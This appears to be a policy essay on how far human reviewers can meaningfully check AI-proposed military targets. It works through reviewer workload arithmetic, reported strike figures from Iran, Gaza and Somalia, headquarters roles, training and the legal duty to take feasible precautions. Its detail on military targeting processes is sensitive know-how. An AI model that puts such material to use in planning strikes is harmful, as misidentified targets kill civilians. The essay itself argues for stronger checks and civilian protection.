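Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and a headquarters has, for illustration, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people check each target separately, each has 7.2 minutes. Breaks, handovers and meetings take up part of every shift. If they leave nine hours for checking, the time per target falls from 14.4 to 10.8 minutes.

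In 14 minutes a reviewer could open the newest image, compare it with an older one, search a public map for schools and clinics, and record a decision. That leaves no time to order a new image or to find the analyst who wrote the original entry. If a proper check that includes those two steps takes four hours, 1,000 targets need 4,000 hours of work, or about 333 reviewers. The original 20 reviewers could properly check only 60 targets a day. If the software's proposals rose from 100 a day to 1,000, the share that got a proper check would fall from 60 percent to 6 percent.

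Some of those four hours may be waiting time. A reviewer who works on a target for one hour and waits three hours for a satellite image can check other targets during the wait. The 1,000 targets would then need about 83 reviewers instead of 333, although each strike would still have to wait four hours. A command should measure working time and delay separately, because adding reviewers does not shorten the wait for an image.

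Queues can form even when the average workload fits. Suppose every target near housing goes to the one person trained to estimate civilian harm. If targets arrive at random and the checks vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = average check time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. If a check takes 14.4 minutes on average, a target waits about 58 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, and more than four and a half hours at 95 percent. Under the same assumptions, adding a second trained person would cut the longer wait to about four minutes. A commander with a long queue may therefore need one more specialist at the review step rather than faster work from everyone.

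Plans create the same problem. During the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, a single tool produced 6,000 plans in an hour. One planner would need 200 hours to read them at two minutes each.

### How the reported figures compare

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven "suggested hundreds of targets", though some accounts treat all 1,000 as AI suggestions. The reviewers' workload is about the same either way, since they need to check every target the force plans to strike, as well as the proposals they reject.

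The first day was unusually busy. Over 38 days, US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day. At that rate, the 20 reviewers in the example would have 42 minutes per target, and a four-hour check of every target would take about 114 reviewers. A team that large is plausible for a command fighting a major war. The public figures do not show how many people actually reviewed the targets or how long they took.

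Official statements about speed are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that Pentagon systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said they had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. These figures must describe different parts of the process. The figure in seconds probably covers work the software does by itself, since nobody can open and compare two images that quickly. Stanley added that AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but his statement gives no error rate or review time.

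In the best-known staffing comparison, about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. If a force kept the other 1,980 people as reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, they could spend almost 24 person-hours on each of 1,000 targets. The four-hour check would need about a sixth of them.

That calculation assumes that the 1,980 people have the right skills and that the exercise result would hold in a war. The comparison also covers time-critical targets, which may move or disappear within hours. Many of the first targets in Iran were fixed sites that staff could have reviewed long before the war.

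At the other extreme, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets in Gaza, though this is disputed. In a more sweeping retelling, Responsible Statecraft, citing +972 Magazine, writes that approval processes shrank to "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

If the claim is true, a shortage of reviewers does not fully explain the 20-second checks. At that rate, one person could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. Twenty reviewers who spent 14.4 minutes on each name could have checked all 37,000 people on Lavender's list in 37 days. That would still have been brief for a decision to kill someone, but it is 43 times as long as 20 seconds. An army with thousands of intelligence staff could presumably have found 20 reviewers, so the 20 seconds would reflect what commanders asked for more than what was possible.

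### Better checks or more targets

Supporters of AI targeting argue that the time it saves can go into better checks. Drew Cukor estimated that gathering data once left analysts only 3 percent of their time for analysis. At that rate, 20 analysts with a combined 240 hours and 100 targets would have had 4.3 minutes of analysis per target. If software cut gathering to half of their time, they would have 120 hours for analysis, or 7.2 minutes per target even with 1,000 targets.

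The gain depends on how much gathering the software removes. With ten times as many targets, analysis has to rise from 3 to 30 percent of the working day to keep the time per target the same. If it rises only to 20 percent, each target gets 2.9 minutes. A command could find out whether its time per target has risen or fallen by timing the work before and after it adopts the software.

AI can also examine material that nobody would otherwise see. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If a school's new playground appears in one of those images, software may be the only way to find it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that AI can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, but accepts that there is a serious case for its speed and scale.

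Delaying a strike to check the target can also lead to deaths. Suppose a detection has a 90 percent chance of being a missile launcher that will soon fire on a town and kill five people, and a 10 percent chance of being a fuel lorry with one driver. An immediate strike would kill 0.1 civilians on average, while a four-hour check would lead to 4.5 deaths on average if it left time for a launcher to fire. For a warehouse with a 1 percent chance of being a school with 150 people inside, an immediate strike would kill 1.5 civilians on average, and waiting a day might do no harm. A single time limit for every target therefore makes little sense, though these estimates do not settle whether a strike is lawful.

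The case for an immediate strike depends on the threat being real. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 thought it had about a minute to act, and waiting would probably have corrected the mistake.

Critics expect armed forces to use the saved time to attack more targets. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, specialists in the law of war, point out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so limited staff and moral and practical considerations have held down the number of attacks. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If a force attacks them all, destruction could increase enormously even if every target is correct and every strike is lawful, so better checking would not prevent the increase.

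Striking more targets also means making more mistakes, unless the error rate falls in proportion. A force that strikes 100 targets with a 2 percent error rate hits two wrong ones. If it strikes 1,000 and better checks halve the error rate to 1 percent, it hits ten. The larger campaign is more accurate per strike but also more harmful, because it hits more wrong targets.

Craig Jones, a political geographer who studies military lawyers, says in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that these systems reduce tens of thousands of hours of human work to "seconds and minutes". Some of those hours were presumably spent catching errors. Defense One argues that the Minab school strike showed targeting moving faster than people could validate it, but traces the pressure for speed to the Vietnam War and Cold War nuclear planning. If that history is right, AI removed an obstacle to the speed commanders already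 wanted.

So far, the public evidence supports the critics' view of how armed forces use the time AI saves. The number of targets in Iran rose sharply, and Lavender's operators reportedly lowered the score needed to put someone on the target list when they ran short of targets. No published figures show a matching rise in the time spent on checks. But the software doesn't require armed forces to choose more targets over more checking, and Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI.

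### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, has tried to find out whether AI changed the results of US strikes in Somalia. It published the study in November 2026 with The Intercept, where it appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Maven's image-recognition software reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson. The study compares the alleged US strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the last row of the table follows:

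| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

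Chance could explain part of the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference between the two shares at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

The larger difficulty is that AI was not the only change. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

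Judging by later figures, policy seems to strongly affect the number of strikes. Common Dreams cites a count of 48 US strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. The US military had Maven throughout Biden's term, yet it carried out only about 13 strikes a year in Somalia. The number rose again in Trump's second term, to at least 104 in 2026 by the start of December (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

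The records are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that a broad definition of a US strike can include attacks by others. A narrow definition could miss covert US strikes. If the mix of forces changed between the two periods, the apparent American record could change as well.

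A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of AI. It cannot show that Maven increased the harm from each strike, because Maven may have reduced it while looser rules raised it by more. The study acknowledges that other factors contributed. The figures are consistent with its more modest conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or improved accuracy in Somalia. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The study covers Maven's early image-recognition software, so it cannot settle whether that is true of the current system.

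Researchers could learn more by dividing the records at March 2017 as well as at December 2017. A jump in harm after March would suggest that the rules were responsible, while a jump after December would suggest Maven or something else that changed then. With so few strikes, the answer would be rough. It would be best to compare strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Outcomes are also becoming harder to study. DeCamp reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

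### The congressional hearing of September 2026

Whether approval means much at such speeds came before Congress on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the hearing's co-chairs, Representatives James McGovern and Chris Smith, and five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
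- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The arithmetic supports their concern, since a person can formally approve 1,000 targets in a day without having time to examine them. But the witnesses included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, who would be better able to say how long reviews actually take.

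Some critics want more than better review. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. This would relieve the pressure AI puts on reviewers, but it would also remove software that could search for signs of civilians in images no analyst has time to open.

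### Ways to ration review

A command that keeps using the software but cannot check every target properly has to decide which targets get the most review time. Each way of deciding lets some errors through, and reviewers need to know which kinds.

**Stakes and reversibility.** Suppose 40 of the 1,000 targets are close to homes, schools or hospitals. If the 20 reviewers spend four hours on each of these, they have 80 hours left for the other 960, or five minutes each. If 1 percent of the 960 are wrong and a five-minute check catches a third of those errors, six or seven wrong targets still get through.

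Staff can also missort a target. If a database labels a school as a barracks, they will put it among the low-risk targets, so they should sort by outside evidence, such as a civilian map or a recent image, as well as by the label. Decisions that staff can reverse need less review. For example, if an output only sends a drone to look at a site, a mistake wastes a flight. But staff should mark that output "unchecked", or somebody may later use it as evidence for a strike.

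Reviewers can start with the targets whose newest evidence is oldest. If 250 of the 1,000 targets have no image from the past year, reviewers could spend 58 minutes on each of those and no time on the rest. This would catch many changes of use, but it would miss a decoy photographed that morning. The age limit also has to depend on the target. A year-old image of a bridge may still be useful, but a launcher may have moved within an hour of being photographed.

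Reviewers can focus on targets where sources disagree. If a model and an analyst disagree about 180 of the 1,000 targets, the reviewers have 80 minutes for each disputed one. This method misses errors that the model and the analyst share, so staff still need to sample the targets on which they agree. Targets with only one source can't be compared this way, but staff can treat them as disputed until a second source confirms them.

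Review requires 333 people only if all the work has to happen in one day. The same 20 people could give 1,000 fixed targets a four-hour check in 17 days, before any fighting starts. Checking early probably takes fewer resources than any other way to improve review, but buildings can change use after the check. If one site in 200 changes use each year and the average check is 18 months old, seven or eight of the 1,000 checks will be out of date when the war begins. A brief final comparison with a new image can catch some of these changes. Early checks cannot cover moving targets or sites that planners add at the last minute.

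The software can stop proposing targets when the queue exceeds what reviewers can handle, for example when it holds more than one shift's work. If the command enforces this rule, no target goes ahead without a check. However, some real launchers stay off the list and may fire, so the software should put the most urgent proposals first. Reviewers may also rush to get the queue moving again, which would keep the queue short but make the checks worse. Staff could detect this by timing the checks and planting known errors.

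Commanders will want an exception for troops under attack. The exception is reasonable, but it can grow until it covers most strikes. The software should therefore record each use of the exception, who authorised it and which checks that person skipped.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest limits that would reduce the number of strikes and shorten the queue. The law could allow AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, or presume them illegal when civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. A target wrongly labelled "high-value" would still get through. Shereshevsky also warns that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians.

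A command can combine several of these methods. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 targets are fixed sites that passed a full check before the war, and each needs a ten-minute comparison with a new image. That takes 117 of the 240 hours, leaving enough time for four-hour checks on 30 of the 300 new targets. The other 270 have to wait unless the commander decides to strike some after a shorter check. Before deciding, the commander should see that number and the list of checks that nobody has done.

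## The people who check: roles, skills and authority

Before an operation starts, a headquarters has to decide who checks what and which of those people can stop the process. Somebody also has to keep a list of the checks so that the commander can see which ones nobody has done, and the list matters only if somebody can hold a strike because of it.

### Nine roles in a headquarters

The table shows one workable division of the work. In a small headquarters one person may fill several roles.

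| Role | Question to answer | Information needed | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is the software working normally and within its operating limits? | Model version, state of the data feeds, tested conditions | Switch off a faulty feed or function |
| Intelligence analyst | Does the evidence support this output? | Original images and reports, with their dates | Reject the output, request new evidence |
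| Targeting officer | Has this target passed every required check? | Target folder, vetting result, open objections | Hold the target or send it back |
| Data steward | Is the database entry current and undisputed? | History of the entry, notes in other systems | Mark the entry as disputed, get it corrected |
| Model evaluator | How often is this model wrong in these conditions? | Test results, checked samples, notice of updates | Narrow the operating limits, suspend a version |
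| Integrator | Do users understand what the software shows them? | Users' complaints, developers' plans | Change the screen, delay an update |
| Legal adviser | Would this attack be lawful on the known facts? | The evidence, its weak points, expected civilian harm | Advise against the attack, ask for more facts |
| Civilian-harm specialist | Who lives, works or studies here, and when? | Local maps and listings, recent images, no-strike list | Request a hold, propose another time or weapon |
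| Commander | Is the remaining doubt acceptable? | Unresolved objections, checks not done | Approve, wait or cancel |

Some roles should stay separate, because a model evaluator who also has to deliver the model on time has a reason to accept a weak test. The UK Ministry of Defence policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) guards against this by giving the final check of a model to a separate team with its own data. A targeting officer whose superiors count targets per day has a similar reason to overlook an objection.

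The integrator is probably the least familiar of the nine. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) use the term for people who fit AI into an existing organisation and explain developers and users to each other. Developers may know little about military work, and officers little about software. The paper is about AI advice on whether to go to war, but targeting staff face the same gap. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or a user error and overlook the work that should have connected developers and users.

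If analysts read a detector's raw score of 94 as a 94 percent chance of being right, an integrator who works with both analysts and developers can find the misunderstanding and have the developers relabel or recalibrate the score. Sometimes the integrator has to resist what users ask for. Müller and colleagues cite US military planning tools from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible options. Users might similarly like a screen without caveats and be misled by it.

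Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI* that future commanders must understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them as well as work with them. Commanders do not need to know how to build a model to do this. In practice, it could mean knowing to ask when the model was last tested at night, and recognising that being told it is very accurate does not answer the question.

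### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to judge a case without the software. Someone who cannot tell a launcher from a crane can only agree with the software's label or guess. A unit can test this by giving each reviewer 50 old cases with the source data but without the software's answers. A reviewer who does badly needs more training before checking that kind of output alone.

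The reviewer also needs the system's operating limits and a short list of its known errors, such as "confuses fuel tankers with launchers" or "drops caveats from translated reports". Reviewers need to be able to get the source data during their shift, without waiting until morning for another headquarters to send the original image. They also need enough time to use these resources, and 20 seconds per target is too short.

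Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject or hold an output without being punished. Suppose reviewers hold 20 fixed targets in a month for two hours each, and new evidence shows that five were wrong. The holds add 40 hours of delay and prevent five mistaken strikes. If the commander criticises reviewers for the other 15 holds, which look like wasted effort, they will learn to speak up only when they are certain, and several of the five errors would then get through.

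Supervisors can instead judge reviewers on planted test cases, which would also expose a reviewer who holds everything.

Differences in rank make it harder to object. Müller and colleagues warn that power imbalances can keep integrators silent about risks, and that powerful users could overrule them or dismiss those who work as outside consultants. A junior analyst who doubts a general's preferred target is in a similar position. JSP 936 requires British defence organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to discuss problems with an AI system. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must also take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The public version does not specify who may withdraw a system during a night shift, so each headquarters has to decide.

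### Training to build AI and training to check it

The US Army created a career field, 49B, for AI and machine-learning officers on 31 October 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), officers could apply in January and early February 2026, and successful applicants were due to transfer by 1 October. It was unclear how many officers the Army wanted. The Army's announcement, *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025), promises graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. It does not list checking AI outputs among the officers' duties.

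Training for ordinary staff officers has a similar emphasis. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective that 130 students completed in 2026. Nearly two-thirds had little or no experience of using AI in operations. The students learned how language models work, then built AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks for a user) to solve problems in their next units. The instructors expect nearly three times as many students to leave with these skills the following year.

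One instructor compares AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so that they know what to do when it malfunctions. But an AI error can be harder to notice than a jammed rifle, because a summary that has lost an important caveat reads as smoothly as a correct one. Hauck's article mentions no exercise in which students look for wrong outputs.

Learning to build AI helps people check its outputs. An officer who knows that a language model generates likely continuations of text will be less surprised when it produces a plausible but false statement. But building mainly gives people practice in making a tool work, so reviewers also need practice in noticing when it has failed. A tool's builder may also be the wrong person to review it, because they have already decided that its design makes sense.

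A course in checking could fit into the same 48 hours. If students spent eight of those hours on a mix of right and wrong outputs, at six minutes each, they would review 80. Some cases should have no clear answer, because reviewers also need to practise asking for more evidence.

The US military has run training that comes closer to this. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reports that the Army revived its school for red teams, independent groups that challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and held the first course from August to October 2023. The teams were meant partly to prevent mistaken target identification. The Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. In June 2025, a week-long pilot course taught staff to assess civilian harm, including harm from misidentified targets, according to the Department of War's *Annual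 Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

Each of these courses taught people to look for mistakes, though none was mainly about AI. The Army has since halted funding for the red-team instructors, while expanding its training for people who build AI.

Britain has focused more on governance posts. Under JSP 936, each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper assurance. When a system moves from developers to an operational unit, the receiving unit's officer must understand and accept the risk. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance. A safety or quality manager can serve as the ethics manager if they are competent and independent enough.

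These people can make a project safer, but they are not present when an analyst uses the AI. The provision in JSP 936 closest to daily checking recommends that a subject expert make additional checks when AI supports important or risky decisions. JSP 936 does not define that expert's qualifications, and when the ministry published it in November 2024, no AI-specific role had a set competency profile. It does require training and supervision until staff are competent.

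Less is public about comparable roles elsewhere. NATO was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in 2024, according to JSP 936. Such a standard could help allies trust one another's systems, but the allies would still need people to check the outputs. Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies AI in decisions to go to war, finds that governments have invested in AI literacy and argues that they also need people and institutions that challenge assumptions. Staff who understand AI may still agree with a wrong output if nobody has the job of disputing it.

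### Too few specialists

Training in AI cannot make up for the shrinking of the targeting profession, which Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, has criticised. Shanahan is not an opponent of military AI, and later became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Just Security's *Lt. Gen. (ret.) John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*. The shortage he describes also takes time to fix. A command with 60 experienced targeting officers could give each of them two trainees and eventually have 180 officers, but in the meantime the original 60 would have less time to work on targets.

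The US has also lost most of its civilian-harm specialists. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a 133-action plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the DoD Inspector General. That month, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops methods and training for this work. On 3 March, according to The Spokesman-Review, employees of the related policy office learned that their office and the centre would close.

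The centre survived, but its staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Department of War calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, although it is a cut of about 78 percent. Two defence officials said in July 2026 that staffing had not changed since, and that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*).

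The figures for Central Command are less consistent. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and that the command later refilled "a handful" of posts for Iran. The Advocate puts the team's full staff at 16. The figures of ten and 16 may count different posts or refer to different dates. The refilled posts might explain why the command's spokesman denied that only one person was updating the no-strike list.

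Senior officers had advised against going so far. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that Hegseth polled commanders on three options: cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or ending the programme. Nine chose the first, which preserved the most. The two commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme.

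As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a formal decision, but the staff had already gone. One command told the DoD Inspector General that it had given up most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspectors that reviews were under way, but rejected their call for a plan to ensure the department meets its legal duties in this area.

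Where the specialists worked matters as much as how many there were. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Luján's office (2026), senators wrote that the cuts had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. A specialist on such a team can find a clinic before anyone chooses a weapon, whereas investigators can only explain a strike afterward. Senator Jack Reed says in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that Hegseth also pushed out senior military lawyers who advise commanders. If that is right, two of the nine roles weakened at about the same time.

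It is hard to know how many deaths a fuller staff would have prevented. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. A specialist who searched local listings might well have found the Minab school, but could also have relied on the same old database entry as everyone else. Even before the cuts, the programme had trouble with staffing. Fourteen parts of the department told the inspectors that they had struggled to hire and train qualified people, and personnel records had no code for finding staff with these skills. A command that restored the old posts could have trouble filling them.

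Software has taken over some of the work. The centre helped to build a map layer in Maven that shows civilian surroundings, and an AI assistant for analysing information about them. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 percent. The Department of War's report gives no error rate.

The time an AI assistant saves specialists is useful only if somebody measures how often the assistant misses civilians. Suppose it examines 500 sites where civilians are present and misses them at ten. If the remaining specialists have time to recheck 25 sites chosen at random, their sample has only a 40 percent chance of including any of the ten. If they have time to recheck 100, the chance rises to 89 percent. Specialists freed by the assistant could do this checking, but not if the command has already dismissed them.

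### When the supplier evaluates its own product

A headquarters without its own model evaluators has to rely on the company that built the software. If the company reports that its detector is wrong 3 percent of the time, but also owns the test images and decides what counts as an error, the headquarters cannot repeat the test or find out whether it included night-time images. Even an honest company may have tested the detector in conditions that the unit never meets.

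JSP 936 requires British teams to make suppliers show that they are competent, and acknowledges that the ministry may have to build extra assurance capacity if a supplier's evidence is inadequate. Contracts should cover access to data, algorithms and models, and state who owns the tests. These terms matter most when something changes. For example, if a force replaces one company's language model with another's but the first company owns the test set, staff cannot compare the two models on the same cases.

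When its own staff lack the skill, the ministry has to bring in outside experts to supervise them and develop their competence. A unit could apply this by having a contractor run the first evaluation, a joint team run the second and its own staff run the third. It should also keep some test cases hidden from the supplier so that nobody can tune the model to pass them.

Military advisers can also have ties to suppliers. DefenseScoop reports that in June 2025 the US Army commissioned technology executives from companies including Meta and Palantir as reserve lieutenant colonels to serve as senior advisers. They may know more about AI than anyone they work with, but an adviser with ties to a supplier should not decide whether that supplier's product has passed a test.

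### Losing skills that the machine has taken over

Reviewers can lose skills they stop using. Suppose an analyst who used to search raw images for launchers now confirms or rejects boxes that software has drawn. The analyst may still be good at judging a marked vehicle but slower to notice an unmarked one under netting. A recruit who starts with the software may never learn to search raw images.

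Heng names deskilling as one of the main risks of AI decision support, but poses research questions about it and does not measure it. There appears to be no published figure for how quickly targeting analysts lose skill once AI does their routine work, or for how much practice they need to prevent the loss. Shanahan describes a profession that shrank when its usual work changed, largely before AI arrived. This is an indirect warning, and it cannot show how AI affects an individual analyst.

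Analysts need to be able to recognise a launcher, search an unmarked image, trace a claim to its source and work out a simple plan by hand, because they use those skills to catch the software's mistakes. Some other manual skills are not worth keeping. Few analysts need to practise collecting printouts from separate systems, for example. Balis and O'Neill argue that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster.

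JSP 936 calls for training in unusual situations that force people to fall back on other ways of working. A headquarters could switch off the detector for one exercise a month and have analysts search the raw images themselves, to learn whether they can still do the work and how long it takes. Analysts could also judge some real cases before they see the software's answer, which would give them more practice without a separate exercise.

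Units could also produce the missing evidence by having each analyst interpret 100 images without AI on arrival and a similar set six months later. An analyst whose true accuracy stayed at 84 percent could still score about ten points higher or lower the second time by chance, so one person's results mean little. Pooling results from twenty analysts would give a much clearer answer. To learn whether practice helps, the unit could randomly assign half of them to monthly sessions without AI and compare the two groups.

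### A doubt at 02:00

In a fictional headquarters, an analyst on the night shift reviews targets for a 05:00 strike. The target folder describes one of them, a warehouse on the edge of a town, as a missile store. At 23:40 the software labelled a vehicle in the yard as a missile transporter, with a score of 94 percent. At 02:00 the analyst opens the original image and thinks the vehicle is a crane. The image also shows a fence across the yard that does not appear in the folder's older pictures.

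The analyst presses "hold", which prevents anyone from including the warehouse in the strike without dealing with the objection. Before talking to anyone, the analyst writes: "Probably a crane. New fence may separate yard from warehouse. Request image from a lower angle." The software stores this note with the image, the model version, the score and the time.

At 02:05 the analyst calls the targeting officer on shift, who removes the warehouse from the 05:00 strike and checks whether any other part of the plan depends on it. The analyst also calls the operator, who finds that the unit installed a new version of the detector at 22:00. The operator wakes the on-call model evaluator. The test record for the new version includes only 12 night-time images, and that version has made 46 other detections since 22:00. At 02:25 the evaluator suspends the new version and returns the unit to the old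 one. The targeting officer holds three more targets that rely on the new version.

Meanwhile, the data steward sees that the newest evidence in the database entry for the warehouse is three years old, and marks the entry as disputed. The civilian-harm specialist finds a business listing for a construction firm that moved into the yard last year. This makes the crane explanation more plausible, but the warehouse behind the fence could still hold missiles. The targeting officer requests a drone, which can arrive at 03:30.

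Each person can stop a different part of the process:

| Decision | Who may make it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one target | Any reviewer | The commander, with a written reason |
| Suspend a model version | The evaluator, or the operator if the evaluator cannot be reached | The evaluator, after a new test |
| Mark a database entry as disputed | The data steward or any analyst | The organisation responsible for the entry |
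| Hold every target that relies on a suspected fault | The targeting officer | The commander, with a written reason |
| Cancel the strike | The commander | A higher commander |

If the evaluator does not answer the telephone, the operator calls a deputy and the holds stay in place. If a hold expired after 30 minutes, a missed call would have the same effect as an approval. If the commander wants to strike before the drone arrives, perhaps because missiles are about to leave, the analyst's note appears on the approval screen and the legal adviser joins the call. The commander can still go ahead if the attack would be lawful, but must record why it cannot wait.

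In this case the commander waits. At 03:50 the drone's images show a crane beside stacks of concrete pipes. The analyst can see building materials and no missiles through the warehouse's open doors. The legal adviser says that the remaining evidence does not support an attack, and the commander cancels it at 04:10.

The next morning, the data steward sends the new images to the organisation responsible for the official entry and keeps the case open until the correction appears there. The evaluator checks the 46 other detections and tests the new version on more night-time images. The training staff save the crane image for future tests. If the drone had found missiles instead, the strike would have gone ahead late, but the analyst's supervisor should have judged the hold the same way, because the evidence at 02:00 would have been the same.

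## What law and defence policy require

In the night-shift example, the commander waited for a drone. The law of armed conflict might have required that delay, but most of the individual checks that night depended on policy or on the headquarters' own choices.

The basic legal duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must cancel or suspend the attack, even after approval, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In case of doubt, the protocol presumes that a building normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not a military target.

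The US signed the protocol but never ratified it. The US nevertheless accepts the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon explains its view in chapter V of its Law of War Manual, which Woodcock and Dorsey cite alongside Article 57. Under a 2023 revision of the manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The protocol and the manual set much the same requirements for a building on an old target list.

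Neither text lists particular checks. Whether a commander has to order a new image or a second opinion depends on what is feasible.

### What is feasible when a search takes seconds

When they joined the protocol, the UK and several other states defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under this definition, it is hard to justify skipping a check that takes little time or effort. If a command has software that can search for schools around 1,000 proposed targets in a minute, it cannot claim that it lacked time to check.

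A 2000 review of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, conducted by a committee for the prosecutor of the UN war-crimes tribunal, supports this reading. The committee concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets, though commanders and aircrew have some discretion over which means to use. A force therefore does not break the law by lacking AI, but if it has a working search tool, it needs a reason not to use it.

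The search is only part of the check, because analysts must then resolve each flag. If the search flags 50 of the 1,000 targets and each flag takes an analyst an hour, 20 reviewers could finish the 50 hours of work in a day. If it flags 600, they could not finish in time, and the feasible precaution may then be to postpone strikes on unchecked targets that can wait.

It is less clear whether a command can use a shortage of time that it created to justify doing fewer checks. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if very fast operations become normal, lawyers and commanders may come to treat only the checks that fit that pace as "feasible". They cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's model Grok, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a four-hour check of every target would take 8,000 reviewers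 on 12-hour shifts, which a commander could truthfully call impossible.

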